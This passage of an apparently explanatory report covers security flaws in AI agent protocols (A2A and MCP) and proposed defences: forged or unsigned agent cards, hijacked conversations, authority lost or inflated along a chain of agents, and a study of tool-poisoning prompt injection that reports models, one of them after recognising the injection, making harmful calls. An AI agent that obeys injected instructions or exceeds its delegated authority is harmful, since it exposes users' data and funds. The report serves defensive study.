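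Each agent also decides for itself what an authenticated caller may do. A card can state the scopes that each skill requires, but as AGNTCY points out, an A2A request has no field for the skill the caller wants. If the accounting agent requires a payments scope for scheduling payments, it first has to work out from the text of Dana's message whether she is asking for a payment. An MCP server doesn't have this problem, because each call names its tool.

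### What a signature on the card shows

Suppose the assistant has a card that names the accounting firm as its provider. The furniture maker might want to check three claims:

- The accounting firm published the card.
- Nobody has altered it since.
- The agent has the skills it lists.

If the assistant fetched the card over HTTPS from the firm's own domain, it already has good evidence that the firm published the card and nobody changed it on the way. But clients also get cards from registries and local files, and a secure connection to a registry shows only which registry supplied the card. Ghumare describes an attack that exploits this. Someone copies a trusted card and changes only the agent's address, so Dana's assistant would send the invoices to the attacker.

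A2A lets the provider sign the card to prevent this. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the AG2 agent framework, explains that the signature travels with the card, so it still works after someone stores the card or passes it through a registry.

Two programs can write the same card with different spacing or in a different order, which would change the signature. The signer therefore first puts the card into a standard form. It removes unnecessary default values and any existing signatures, sorts the fields and strips out the spacing. It then computes

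signature = Sign(private key, BASE64URL(header) + "." + BASE64URL(standard form)).

BASE64URL encodes data in characters that are safe in a web address. The header identifies the signing algorithm and the key. The client rebuilds the standard form from the card it received and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the agent's address since the card was signed.

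The header's required fields don't include an expiry date, so an old card still passes verification as long as its key is valid. An attacker might be able to present last year's card as current, including an address the firm has since given up.

### Where the client gets the key

The specification says that a signature lets the client verify that a card comes from the provider it names. Ghumare says that signing protects the card's integrity but doesn't establish identity. Which is right depends on how the client got the public key.

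To check a card's signature, a client can use a key from its own store of trusted keys. If the accounting firm gave the furniture maker its key when they signed their contract, a valid signature is strong evidence that the firm published the card. A client can also download the key from an address in the jku field of the signature's header. In that case, a forger can write a card in the firm's name, sign it with their own key, and give an address where they publish that key, and the signature will pass. The specification recommends HTTPS for the download, but HTTPS only confirms that the key came from the forger's address.

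| Evidence | The firm published the card | Nobody has altered it | The agent has the listed skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fetched over HTTPS from the firm's domain | Yes, if the firm still controls the domain | Yes, on the way to the client | No |
| Signature, with a key the firm supplied beforehand | Yes, if the firm has kept its private key secret | Yes, since the firm signed it | No |
| Signature, with a key from the address in the header | Only if the address belongs to the firm | Only since the last signer, who may be a forger | No |

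A client could accept a downloaded key only if it comes from the provider's own domain. The signing rules don't require this, and in Ghumare's Python example the developer decides, by supplying the function that looks up keys. Checking a signature against a key from the provider's domain offers about as much assurance as fetching the card from that domain, and it also works for cards from a registry.

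An attacker can also remove the signature. Clients SHOULD verify at least one signature before they trust a card, but signing is optional for providers (MAY). An attacker can therefore bypass the check with any client that accepts unsigned cards. Refusing those cards would prevent this, but it would also exclude honest agents whose providers don't sign.

AGNTCY offers an Agent Badge, a signed credential that contains the whole Agent Card. Anyone can verify the badge without having dealt with the agent before, so the furniture maker no longer needs a key from every partner. AGNTCY acknowledges that a valid badge shows only where the card came from, and that whether to trust the badge's issuer is a separate decision.

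### How A2ABREAK searched the specification

One of the 11 flaws that Lotfi and colleagues list in A2A 1.0 concerns which keys to trust. In their September 2026 analysis, they looked for attacks that would work even if every party obeyed each MUST and SHOULD in the specification and turned on every optional safeguard, including card signing. They assume the attacker is an authenticated client, agent or intermediary who sends only valid messages.

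This assumption sets a demanding test because it excludes problems that arise only when a developer skips a recommended protection. The key trust flaw isn't a perfect fit, since a store of trusted keys is itself an optional safeguard. But the flaw probably remains even with a store, because the store can't help with a provider whose key isn't in it yet.

The analysis had four steps, with people checking the output between stages:

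1. Language models turned the specification into 929 separate statements and checked each one against the text.
2. The software kept the 283 statements that describe a state, such as "working", or a move from one state to another. It used them to build a state machine, a map of everything that can happen in an exchange and under what conditions. After it merged duplicates, the map had 37 states and 76 transitions.
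3. A language model searched the map for weak points, such as a sensitive step with no authorization rule. Five runs produced 17 candidate flaws.
4. An automated check rejected one candidate. Three of the paper's authors reviewed the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, set one aside as a duplicate, and rejected four because an existing rule already prevented the attack.

| Stage of the exchange | Confirmed flaws |
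|---|---|
| Discovery | Nobody verifies skill claims; the rules don't settle which signing keys to trust |
| Initiation | A client can enter another client's conversation |
| Task execution | Updates can continue after access ends; artifacts sent in pieces lack an integrity check; a task can change between a check and its use; nobody verifies the web address for updates |
| Interruption | A permission can grow beyond its purpose; identity gets lost over several hops; agents can wait for each other in a circle; a paused task has no time limit |

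Leaving out the duplicate, 11 of 15 candidates were real, which gives a precision of 73.3%. Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision P with recall R, the share of real flaws that a method finds:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

A precision of 11/15 and an F1 of 84.6% imply a recall of 1. The calculation counts only flaws among A2ABREAK's own candidates, so a flaw that none of the five runs proposed can't lower the score. A2ABREAK may therefore have missed flaws in A2A, and nobody has an independent list of them to compare against.

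A separate test suggests that the method misses things. Lotfi and colleagues ran the map-building part on 14 older protocols that already had state machines drawn up by researchers. It recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions when a language model decided which labels meant the same thing. If it missed a similar share of A2A's transitions, it would also have missed any flaws that depend on them.

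Given only the specification, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed nine attacks over two runs. All nine failed verification, mostly because existing rules already prevented them. The map therefore seems to help, although the comparison is uneven, with five runs using the map and only two without it. One complete pass cost about $41, so A2A's maintainers could afford to repeat the analysis for every new version.

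Lotfi and colleagues studied the specification and didn't attack any working agents. Their findings concern what the specification allows, and developers may have added protections it doesn't require.

### Skills that nobody has checked

Suppose the furniture maker starts importing timber and needs customs declarations. The accounting firm doesn't handle them, so Dana's assistant looks for another agent. Ghumare notes that A2A has no standard registry and doesn't define what any skill means. A model or the developer's own rules must therefore match the job to a card. The assistant finds an agent whose card lists customs declarations and includes convincing sample requests. The Agentic AI Foundation describes such examples as "closer to product copy than to documentation".

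The agent accepts the job, copies the contracts and invoices it receives, and returns an invented declaration. It follows every rule in the specification and triggers no errors. Its card may even carry a valid signature, because the dishonest owner signed it. The skills listed on a card, like MCP's tool annotations, are the provider's own claims. The assistant may then pass the declaration, with its invented figures, to another agent.

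The client's model reads the card's descriptions and sample requests, so an attacker can also mislead the assistant by putting instructions there, much as in tool poisoning. Ghumare therefore recommends treating every card as untrusted input.

A false skill claim matters much less when it comes from the accounting firm, because the furniture maker presumably chose the firm for its reputation and can sue it. Web security has never covered whether a company is good at its job, and people judge that in other ways. The danger grows when software chooses an unfamiliar agent from a list, which A2A's system of cards and skills makes possible.

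Lotfi and colleagues propose letting third parties sign individual skills. A customs brokers' association, for example, could test an agent and sign a statement that names the agent, its key, the skill and a period of validity. Clients would have to verify the statement before delegating sensitive work. They would also have to get the association's key from a source they already trusted, never from an address in the card, so that a forger couldn't invent an association.

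This would be useful if suitable associations existed. Somebody would have to define what "customs declarations" covers and test for it, and the agent's owner could change its model the day after the test. Lotfi and colleagues accept that the signature wouldn't guarantee the agent's behaviour at runtime. An agent could also do excellent customs work while copying the contracts, so a test of skill might not expose the theft.

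### Conversations without an owner

Dana's company sends the accounting agent many invoices, and the agent may need to remember earlier ones. A2A groups related tasks and messages under a context ID. The agent can use the context to keep a conversation's history, which might include Dana's suppliers, their prices and the payments she has approved.

Suppose a rival furniture maker uses the same accounting agent. The rival logs in with its own valid credential and sends a message with Dana's context ID and no task ID. The specification allows a client to start a new task in an existing conversation this way. An agent MUST reject a message whose context ID and task ID don't match, but this message has no task ID to compare. The agent creates a task for the rival and can draw on Dana's history when it answers, so the answer might reveal what she pays for oak. The rival's message also joins the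 history that the agent consults for Dana's next invoice, and could do further damage there.

The attacker needs to know the context ID. The specification's examples use long random IDs that nobody could realistically guess, so the attacker would have to find one in a leaked log or a forwarded message. However, an agent MAY accept IDs that clients make up, and an attacker might guess one like "invoices-october". The specification discourages clients from supplying their own IDs unless they understand how the agent will handle them.

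Sources disagree about whether the specification already forbids the rival's message. Lotfi and colleagues read the specification's mandatory authorization checks as covering only operations on tasks. AGNTCY says the same section requires a check on every A2A operation, which would include sending a message into someone else's conversation, but points out that each agent sets its own authorization boundaries. Under either reading, the accounting agent could confirm that the rival is a paying customer, let the message through and still comply.

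Lotfi and colleagues propose that an A2A agent record who created each context and reject messages from anyone else, unless the owner has agreed to share it. This rule resembles MCP's guidance that servers should tie handles to a verified user. They formally modeled A2A's existing rules in Alloy, a tool that searches for cases in which a rule fails. Alloy found such a case, and the proposed rule removed it. The result supports their logic but can't settle the disagreement about wording, since they built the model from their own reading of the specification.

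Some software already helps with ownership. WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released!* (2026) reports that in June, A2A's Java library gained a way for developers to authorize each user's access to tasks. WildFly says this is particularly useful when one system serves several customers, as the accounting agent does. The announcement doesn't mention contexts, though.

### Rules in the protocol or in each agent

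Lotfi and colleagues reported the two findings they consider most severe to A2A's maintainers: the open conversations and the loss of identity over several hops. They say that the project's Technical Steering Committee has responded and is working with them on the specification, but they don't describe the response or any agreed wording. A working draft that AGNTCY quoted in August tightens a related rule. When an agent pauses a task to ask for authorization, it must not treat the pause itself as permission, or assume that a credential it receives covers later messages. The new rule doesn't assign an owner to a context.

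The maintainers have reasons to keep the protocol small. The accounting firm can protect its agent with the login system, certificates and logs it already has, and its security staff know how these tend to fail. Its partners can do the same with different products. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* presents this ability to work across different technology without a shared platform as a main attraction.

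Leaving authorization to each operator has advantages too. At one company, everyone in the office might need to continue the same conversation about invoices, while at another only the finance director should see it. A protocol that fixed these boundaries would suit some companies badly. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* similarly attributes the main risks to how people implement and use A2A. Google, which created A2A, had a coordination team on that document, so the paper isn't an entirely independent defence of the protocol.

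If the specification leaves something vaguely to implementers, Lotfi and colleagues don't treat that as a deliberate exclusion, so the gap can still count as a vulnerability under A2ABREAK's definition of a flaw. AGNTCY calls the boundary between the protocol and its implementers deliberate. Someone who agrees with AGNTCY could accept that every attack is real and still blame the developer who failed to prevent it.

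Lotfi and colleagues have the better case on context ownership. Their rule allows shared conversations, so it would restrict operators little, and a server that authenticates every request can already identify who created each context. A protocol rule can't settle skill claims the same way, because checking them requires competent testers, which a rule can't supply.

The accounting firm may well have added an ownership check, but Dana's assistant has no way to find out. The card has no standard field for the check, the signature doesn't cover it, and the assistant can't see the internal workings of the firm's agent. Her company could ask for the check in its contract with the firm, but that wouldn't help with an agent the assistant found in a registry that morning.

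## Authority passed along a chain of agents

Suppose the accounting firm doesn't prepare tax returns itself. Its agent sends the furniture maker's invoices to a tax firm's agent, which needs access to the furniture maker's account at the tax authority. The furniture maker has a contract with the accounting firm, but nobody at the furniture maker has heard of the tax firm. Someone there still has to decide whether to give the tax firm's agent access.

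### What each party knows about Dana

A2A establishes identity separately at each connection. Dana's assistant authenticates to the accounting agent, which then authenticates to the tax agent with its own credential. A2A has no standard field to identify the person who started the job.

| Party | Whom it can identify | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | Dana's assistant, and Dana if the assistant's token identifies her | That Dana asked for this work |
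| Tax agent | The accounting agent | That the job began with Dana's company |
| Tax authority | Whoever logs in to approve the access | Which agents are involved, and who started the job |
| Dana | Her assistant | Which agent wants the access, and why |

The accounting agent can write in its message that the job is for Dana, but the tax agent can't check this.

A2A lets an agent ask for a credential it lacks. Under the A2A Protocol specification, the tax agent pauses its task in a state that means "authorization required" and explains what it needs. The accounting agent can then pause its own task for the same reason, and so can Dana's assistant if it is also working on an A2A task. The request moves up the chain until it reaches Dana.

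### Multi-hop identity loss

Lotfi and colleagues found that this request reaches the user without the information she needs to judge it, a problem they call multi-hop identity loss. In their scenario, an attacker controls the middle agent, here the accounting agent. A2A doesn't require the request to identify the original principal (the person whose authority the job depends on), the chain it passed through, or the agent that first made it.

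The request appears to Dana to come from her own assistant, and she can't tell whether a tax agent needs the access or the accounting agent is requesting it for its own use. The tax authority can't judge the request either. It may recognise Dana when she logs in, but it gets no information from A2A about who started the job or which agents will use the access. Dana will probably see some explanation, since the specification normally requires one with each pause, but each agent writes its own, so a dishonest accounting agent can replace the tax agent's.

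The credential is also at risk on its way back. By default, the tax agent has to arrange to receive it outside the A2A messages. Companies can instead agree to send it through the chain, where every agent in between is exposed to it. The specification recommends that such a credential work only for the agent that requested it, but Lotfi and colleagues point out that nobody can ensure this without knowing which agent made the request. A dishonest accounting agent could therefore keep the credential and use it again. Direct delivery reduces this danger, but it doesn't help Dana decide whether to approve the request.

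They modeled the problem in TLA+, a language for describing how a system can change step by step, and used a program called TLC to search for sequences of steps that break a security rule. TLC found one under A2A's existing protections, but the rule held when they added a signed record of the delegation. This supports their proposed fix, with the same caveat as their Alloy model.

They want A2A to define this record as a core field or a standard extension, and to require it in every authorization request. They argue that the record belongs in the protocol because every participant has to enforce it.

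### What a delegation record needs

A delegation record travels with the job and shows where its authority came from. To be useful to the tax authority, it would need five properties:

- **Original principal.** The record identifies Dana or her company, with evidence that an intermediary can't forge.
- **Intermediaries.** It lists the assistant, the accounting agent and the tax agent in order.
- **A limit that can only narrow.** Each agent can pass on some or all of its permissions but can't add any, so permissions(n + 1) ⊆ permissions(n).
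- **Expiry.** The authority ends at a fixed time, and no agent can extend it.
- **Binding to the holder.** Only the agent that received the authority can use it, so a stolen copy is worthless.

### Token Exchange and sender-constrained tokens

OAuth's Token Exchange standard provides some of these properties. The accounting agent sends the user's token and its own credential to an authorization server and asks for a new token. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that the new token has separate fields for the user (sub) and the agent acting for her (act). If the tax agent makes another exchange, the server can nest the earlier agents inside the act field. The tax authority would then see Dana as the user, the tax agent as the current actor, and the accounting agent and Dana's assistant as earlier actors. Because each recipient gets its own token, agents don't have to forward the tokens they receive,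 a practice MCP forbids.

Token Exchange can record the original chain in nested `act` fields, so Prakash (2026) seems wrong to object, in *AIP*, that it keeps no such record. *Bounded Agents* (2026) makes the better objection that recording a chain doesn't narrow the authority passed along it. The authorization server can issue fewer scopes at each exchange, but the standard doesn't require it to. Scopes also can't rule out dangerous combinations of actions, such as reading documents and emailing them to a stranger.

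OAuth also offers audience restriction, which MCP already uses to bind a token to one server, and sender-constraining, which ties a token to the agent that holds it. Sender-constraining works through mutual TLS or DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). With DPoP, the tax agent signs a proof for each request with a private key, and the tax authority checks that the token belongs to that key. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes these methods as mature but says it is an open question whether they can be combined to govern untrusted agents.

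| Property | Token Exchange | Audience restriction | Sender-constraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original principal | Yes | No | No |
| Intermediaries | Yes, if the server nests them | No | No |
| Limit that can only narrow | Only if the server enforces it | Limits the recipient, not the action | No |
| Expiry | Set by the server for each new token | No | No |
| Binding to the holder | No | No | Yes |

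Getting three companies and a tax authority to accept the same evidence is harder. *HDP* (2026) points out that every exchange needs an authorization server that the agent can reach. The tax firm also has to trust the server that vouches for Dana, which normally requires a prior agreement. HDP proposes a signed record that is extended with each delegation and that any recipient can verify offline. The record is meant to complement Token Exchange, through which access tokens would still be issued.

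### An intermediary that raises its own limit

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tested a delegation record in a simulated insurance claim. A client started the job, a patient's agent specified what it authorized, and a hospital's agent passed this on to an insurer's agent. Each sender signed its request with its own private key. A separate record contained the authorization and the path it had taken.

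The prototype rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including forged senders, repeated requests and changes to the amount. In the attack that got through, the researchers gave one of the delegations an added permission to approve reimbursements. The software checked that the right agents appeared in the right order but didn't compare their permissions. Since the researchers tested this check in isolation, the result doesn't show that an outsider could have made the change.

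The next test simulated a dishonest insider. All the programs that created or checked authorization records shared one secret key, so anyone able to check a record could also write a new one. The hospital's agent used the key to produce a record that raised the maximum claim from €120 to €9,000 and passed every check. An accounting agent with such a key could do the same to a spending limit Dana had set. The tax agent therefore needs to verify Dana's original grant without being able to rewrite it. Public-key signatures make this possible.

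The checks raised the median processing time from about 0.02 to 5.11 milliseconds and the message size from 513 to 3,870 bytes. These figures exclude network delays, and the agents knew the path in advance. The extra time would hardly matter to Dana, since a language model usually takes much longer to respond.

### A token that only narrows

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), from March 2026, uses public-key signatures and enforces narrowing. It builds on Biscuit, an existing token format in which each holder can add restrictions but can't remove earlier ones. In Dana's case, it would work like this:

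1. Her company's system signs the first block. This sets the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations.
2. Her assistant adds a block that delegates the bookkeeping and tax work to the accounting agent, and signs it.
3. The accounting agent adds another block, which lets the tax agent prepare a return but do nothing else.
4. The tax agent presents the whole chain to the tax authority's server, which checks every signature and applies the restrictions in every block.
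5. The tax agent can add a final block with its result and costs.

If the accounting agent tried to add permission to make payments, the server would reject the chain. The last block is less trustworthy unless another party checks the result and signs too, because the tax agent is reporting on its own work.

The budget sets a ceiling for each token, but the server doesn't add up what the agent has already spent. An agent with a one-euro budget could spend one euro several times unless other software kept count.

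AIP adds little delay. A token with five delegations is smaller than 2.5 kilobytes, and verification takes less than a millisecond. In ten runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, in which one agent delegated work to another, AIP accounted for 2.35 of 2,749 milliseconds on average. All the tests ran on one machine, and Prakash leaves testing A2A delegation between real organisations to future work.

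The security results need more caution. AIP rejected all 600 attack attempts, but these were six attacks repeated 100 times each. Ordinary signed tokens also stopped four of the six. The other two attacks, exceeding the maximum number of delegations and leaving a delegation's purpose blank, break rules that AIP itself introduced. The comparison shows that AIP enforces its own rules, but it doesn't measure how much harm those two rules would prevent.

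AIP requires companies to publish their agents' public keys or give the agents identifiers that contain them. Every agent that delegates has to sign a block, and every server has to check the full chain. A server that skips the checks can still grant access it shouldn't. Prakash acknowledges that the token alone doesn't stop someone from replaying a stolen copy before it expires, so AIP would still need something like DPoP to bind the token to its holder. AIP has no working system for cancelling tokens, so it relies on ones that last less than an hour. If the tax agent waited overnight for Dana's approval, it would need a new token.

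### Permissions for one task

AGNTCY's task-based access control lets an administrator decide which tools an agent may call and which calls need a person's approval. The tax firm's administrator could let the firm's agent draft returns but require approval to file them. When the agent tried to file one, the system would stop the call and send a notification to a registered device, naming the agent and the tool. The system checks the rules at every call, so a change to them can take effect without waiting for a token to expire.

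These rules cover what an agent may do in general but, despite the name, don't yet tie its authority to Dana's particular job. They also work only when the agent calls a named tool, such as one on an MCP server, so they can't check the accounting agent's A2A request to the tax agent.

AGNTCY's August 2026 proposal would need three new pieces:

- An A2A extension in which the caller states the operation it wants. The statement could only restrict what the caller was already allowed to do.
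- A connection between AGNTCY's approval system and A2A's "authorization required" state, so that the request could reach Dana through the chain.
- A signed authorization for the task, containing the permitted action, a short lifetime, limits on delegation and proof of which agent may use it.

The third piece could provide all five properties of a delegation record. AGNTCY's example combines the user and actor fields from Token Exchange with a task ID, a key that binds the token to its holder, and a specific action. But AGNTCY doesn't issue such tokens today, and its account of the proposal includes no measurements.

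The proposal also requires administrators to register agents and write rules for them, credential issuers to produce the new authorization, and the tax authority's server to check it. An agent that doesn't support the extension would ignore the stated operation and work as it did before. This makes gradual adoption easier, but Dana's company couldn't assume that the tax firm enforced the restriction.

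### Too many drafts

In June 2026, George Fletcher told the OAuth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the OAuth standards, that he had counted 32 drafts about agents in six months, seven of them on how delegation works (IETF, *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03*, 2026). Fletcher argued that agents need a more capable mechanism than the user and actor fields, but he also asked how many of the proposals anyone had deployed and how many were AI-generated.

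Several drafts address gaps in Token Exchange. The IETF's *OAuth Chain Delegation* (2026) would add a detailed history of each delegation. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a common format for the actor field, which currently differs between token types. Kumar (2026) combines Token Exchange with human consent, sender-constrained tokens and permissions that narrow. Xue (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, adds evidence of the user's consent and covers identity across companies.

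The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, a draft that has since expired, would have required the client to identify a specific agent when asking for the user's consent. That could have helped Dana.

A broader proposal, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), has made more progress. It treats agents like other software that needs an identity, and combines existing standards instead of inventing a new protocol. Each agent gets a unique identifier and short-lived credentials, which its language model must never see. When an agent acts for Dana, information about her has to remain available for access decisions and audit logs. Every company would need a system for issuing and renewing these credentials, and would have to replace the static API keys that many services use. An IETF working group has adopted the draft, and by September a new document had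 replaced the original.

This may be the easiest route for companies that already run such systems. But it is a framework for using standards, so the accounting firm and the tax firm could both follow it and still need to agree on how to represent the chain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that the early proposals have four aims in common: preserving the chain, narrowing permissions at each step, tying authority to a task and keeping evidence for an audit. It describes this as a shared intuition among a few sources, which is far from a settled standard.

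### Valid signatures on the wrong request

Suppose all four organisations adopt the same delegation record. Dana asks for a tax return that leaves out a disputed invoice for oak. The accounting agent's model summarises this as "prepare and file the return from the attached invoices", and attaches all of them. Dana's company has authorised the chain to file returns, so the tax agent files one that includes the disputed invoice, even though every signature is valid and every permission is narrow enough.

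An authenticated action can differ from what the user authorized even when no agent in the chain is dishonest. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes how agents can shorten, change or lose the user's request as they pass it on. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a formal result that a single unverifiable agent undermines verification for every later agent in the chain.

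AIP requires each agent to state the purpose of its delegation, but the accounting agent writes that statement itself. The server checks only that it isn't blank. AGNTCY accepts a similar limit in its own proposal, because a user's objective is ordinary prose and no server further down the chain can check a call against it.

Delegation records can still be useful, even though the objection seems right. A record could stop the tax agent from making payments and later show which agent had passed on the instruction. Some of Dana's wishes could also become limits that software can check. In Donno and colleagues' prototype, the authorization covered a particular beneficiary, treatment and maximum amount. Dana's company could similarly sign a list of the invoices that belong in the return. This would catch the accounting agent's mistake if Dana's assistant had left the oak invoice off the list.

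Another option is to send Dana's original message, signed so that nobody can change it unnoticed, along with the record. The tax agent could compare the message with the accounting agent's summary. But a model would have to interpret the message and might get it wrong, and a company Dana has never dealt with would see everything she wrote.

For something as important as a tax return, it would be safer to ask Dana before filing. The tax authority could show her the total and the invoices behind it, and she would have a good chance of spotting the oak. The accounting agent shouldn't write that summary, since it could repeat its own mistake.

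## What deployed frameworks and servers enforce

The company that makes Dana's assistant probably didn't write all the code itself. Many developers start from an agent framework, a software library such as LangChain that connects a model to its tools. The framework collects the tool descriptions from each MCP server and passes them to the model, so it could inspect them first. Shaikh and Montaruli, researchers at the software-monitoring company Dynatrace, tested whether any popular frameworks do this. They also ran the tools, whereas MCPTox only recorded which calls a model proposed.

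### A planted secret and a stand-in attacker

Their study appeared in November 2026. It covers 11 frameworks and, for comparison, the OpenAI API without a framework. They tested each of these 12 setups with every combination of 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 runs.

In every run, the agent connected to two MCP servers. A benign one offered tools for handling files and making web requests, and a malicious one offered tools with poisoned text. The agent could reach a folder containing a planted secret, and a simulated user sent it a harmless request. A separate web server stood in for the attacker and logged everything it received, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the framework's own logs.

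They skipped 268 runs, mostly because four frameworks didn't support GPT-5.5, and another 237 ended in errors. That left 9,215 valid runs. The attack succeeded in 2,113 of them, so the overall attack success rate was

2,113 ÷ 9,215 = 22.9%.

These successes vary a lot in how much harm they show.

| What the researchers observed | Runs | Share of successes | Share of valid runs |
|---|---|---|---|
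| The secret reached the attacker's server | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| A request reached the attacker's server, but without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The agent made a call the attacker wanted, but nothing reached the attacker's server | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |

Verified theft of the secret therefore happened in 2.8% of valid runs, or about one in 36.

In 1,067 of the runs in the last row, the agent called one of the malicious server's own tools, which recorded the call and returned a dummy reply. A real malicious server could have kept whatever the call contained, so 2.8% is probably too low as a measure of theft. In another 290 runs, the agent read the planted file but sent nothing anywhere, so 22.9% is too high.

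The results are at least repeatable. When Shaikh and Montaruli ran the whole test twice, the overall rate changed by 0.1 percentage points and 93.5% of individual runs had the same outcome. They also checked 1,259 transcripts by hand.

### Where the resistance came from

| Framework | Attack success rate | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| AG2 | 4.6% | It rarely completed outgoing requests |
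| Pydantic AI | 16.6% | It refuses to load two tools with the same name |
| Nine others | 23.4% to 26.1% | |
| smolagents | 34.4% | It presents tools to the model as Python code |

The group of nine includes the OpenAI interface, which scored 25.3% without a framework, so adding a framework made almost no difference on average. Scores for the models, however, ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. The researchers also read the frameworks' code and found that none checks a tool description for instructions or compares it with an earlier version, so nearly all the intentional resistance in the test must have come from the models.

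The gap between the best and worst of the nine frameworks was 10.2 percentage points for a typical model and 36.5 for Llama 4 Maverick. Each pairing of a model and a framework had at most 45 runs, so a gap of ten points is only four or five runs. But the gap for Llama 4 Maverick is large enough that developers who use it should probably compare frameworks.

Pydantic AI did better by accident. In 14 of the 45 scenarios, the malicious server reused the name of an honest tool. Pydantic AI refused to load the duplicate, so 250 runs ended before the model read anything. Without those runs, its rate would be 25.0% (123 ÷ (742 − 250)), about the same as the others.

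With LangChain, LlamaIndex, Google ADK, DSPy and smolagents, two tools with the same name would have caused an error or made the connector drop one of them. Shaikh and Montaruli avoided this by merging the tool lists beforehand and keeping the malicious version. Developers who use those connectors unmodified may therefore be a little safer than the results suggest.

Despite AG2's low rate, the researchers advise against treating it as a secure choice. The models still produced the malicious calls, but the part of AG2 that runs tools rarely completed an outgoing request, and none reached the attacker's server. The study didn't measure how well agents did ordinary tasks without an attack, so AG2 may have failed at useful requests too.

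Anthropic's newer models did much better than its older ones. Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 all stayed below 2%, compared with 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mistral's newer model did worse, with the rate rising from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. Unlike MCPTox, which suggested that more capable models are more vulnerable, these results show no consistent relationship between capability and vulnerability. The researchers think the differences come mainly from how much each company has invested in training its models to resist attacks, though they didn't test this directly.

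In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

A low compliance rate doesn't always mean that the model noticed the attack. DeepSeek-R1 complied in 3.6% of runs here but in 66.0% of the handwritten cases in the MCP-ITP tests. It may have resisted these particular attacks, or it may have struggled to use the tools at all. The study has no measure of ordinary performance to distinguish between the two.

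In a smaller experiment with three agents and three models, Han also found that the results depended heavily on the model. A warning that told the agent to inspect a tool's code before using it cut the share of runs in which the model went along with the attack from 90.6% to 9.4%. When the agent also had a false memory that the user had approved the tool, the share rose to 61.7%. With that memory present, the warning could still stop GLM from going along with the attack, but it mostly failed with DeepSeek and MiniMax.

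Simple attacks worked in Shaikh and Montaruli's study. Poisoned tool descriptions accounted for 1,460 of the 2,113 successes. Instructions in tool annotations worked 24.3% of the time, and invisible characters never worked. Attacks based on tools added during a session succeeded only 3.8% of the time, but that scenario only mentioned such a tool in a description and never added one.

The study covers 12 of about 50 frameworks that support MCP, using models as they were in late July 2026. Every run began with a single request, and the main measure was data theft, so the study provides little evidence about long conversations or agents that damage files. The attacks came from published work, so some models may have been trained on similar ones, and a new kind of attack might succeed more often.

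### A scanner for tool descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli also built a check that a framework could run when it loads a tool. It looks for encoded text, descriptions longer than 500 characters and wording typical of instructions. They tested it on the 45 scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public MCP servers.

| Check | Scenarios caught | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
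| Instruction-like wording | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 of 45 | 3 of 125 |
| Any of the three | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

The second and third checks added three false alarms and caught nothing the first had missed. Six of the nine false alarms came from non-malicious tool descriptions that included an instruction to use another tool on the same server.

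A false-alarm rate of 7.2% can make most alarms false when few tools are poisoned. Suppose a company uses 1,000 tools and ten of them have poisoned descriptions. If the test rates held, the scanner would catch about four of the ten, miss about six, and flag about 71 of the 990 harmless tools. Fewer than one alarm in 15 would be real.

Some of the 25 missed scenarios put their instructions outside the description, where this scanner doesn't look, for example in a tool's results. Others used wording that its patterns didn't cover. The researchers conclude that scanning makes the crudest attacks harder and should be combined with other checks. It may help even less than that, because an attacker could rewrite a description until the scanner accepted it.

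### Five rejected reports

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations before publishing. The organisations turned down all five, for more varied reasons than the researchers suggest in their summary.

The maintainers of MCP's software development kit (SDK), the official library for building clients and servers, received a report about rug pulls, in which a server changes a tool after the user has approved it. They replied that the host's review of each call is the protection against this. A notification of the change wouldn't help, because the attacker controls whether the server sends it.

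LangChain received two reports. It replied to the first that its library should pass on exactly what the MCP server provides and is "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". The second report was that LangChain skips a check on the format of inputs to MCP tools, which LangChain said was intended.

The study didn't test AutoGen, a framework related to AG2, but Microsoft received a report about it. Microsoft pointed out that the attacker would already have to control an MCP server, and that AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. Haystack's maker, deepset, gave a similar response. It expects developers to vet an MCP server as they would any other outside service, but it agreed to clarify its documentation.

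Each organisation leaves the problem to somebody else, a situation Shaikh and Montaruli call a "structural accountability vacuum". The only working defence is therefore the model's own resistance, which no provider guarantees and any update could change.

The vendors' position is reasonable, because MCP makes the host responsible for consent and security policy, and a developer who builds an application on LangChain is building the host. LangChain's maintainers can't know which servers that developer trusts, and a strict filter would block legitimate tools. The words the researchers quote from LangChain's reply don't mention model providers, so the researchers read a little too much into it when they take it to mean that model providers should do the checking.

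The replies are less convincing about rug pulls, which happen after a developer has vetted the server. The host's review is often just an approval prompt, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. A framework could pin each description and report any change without deciding whom to trust, but none of the tested frameworks does this.

### Servers without authentication

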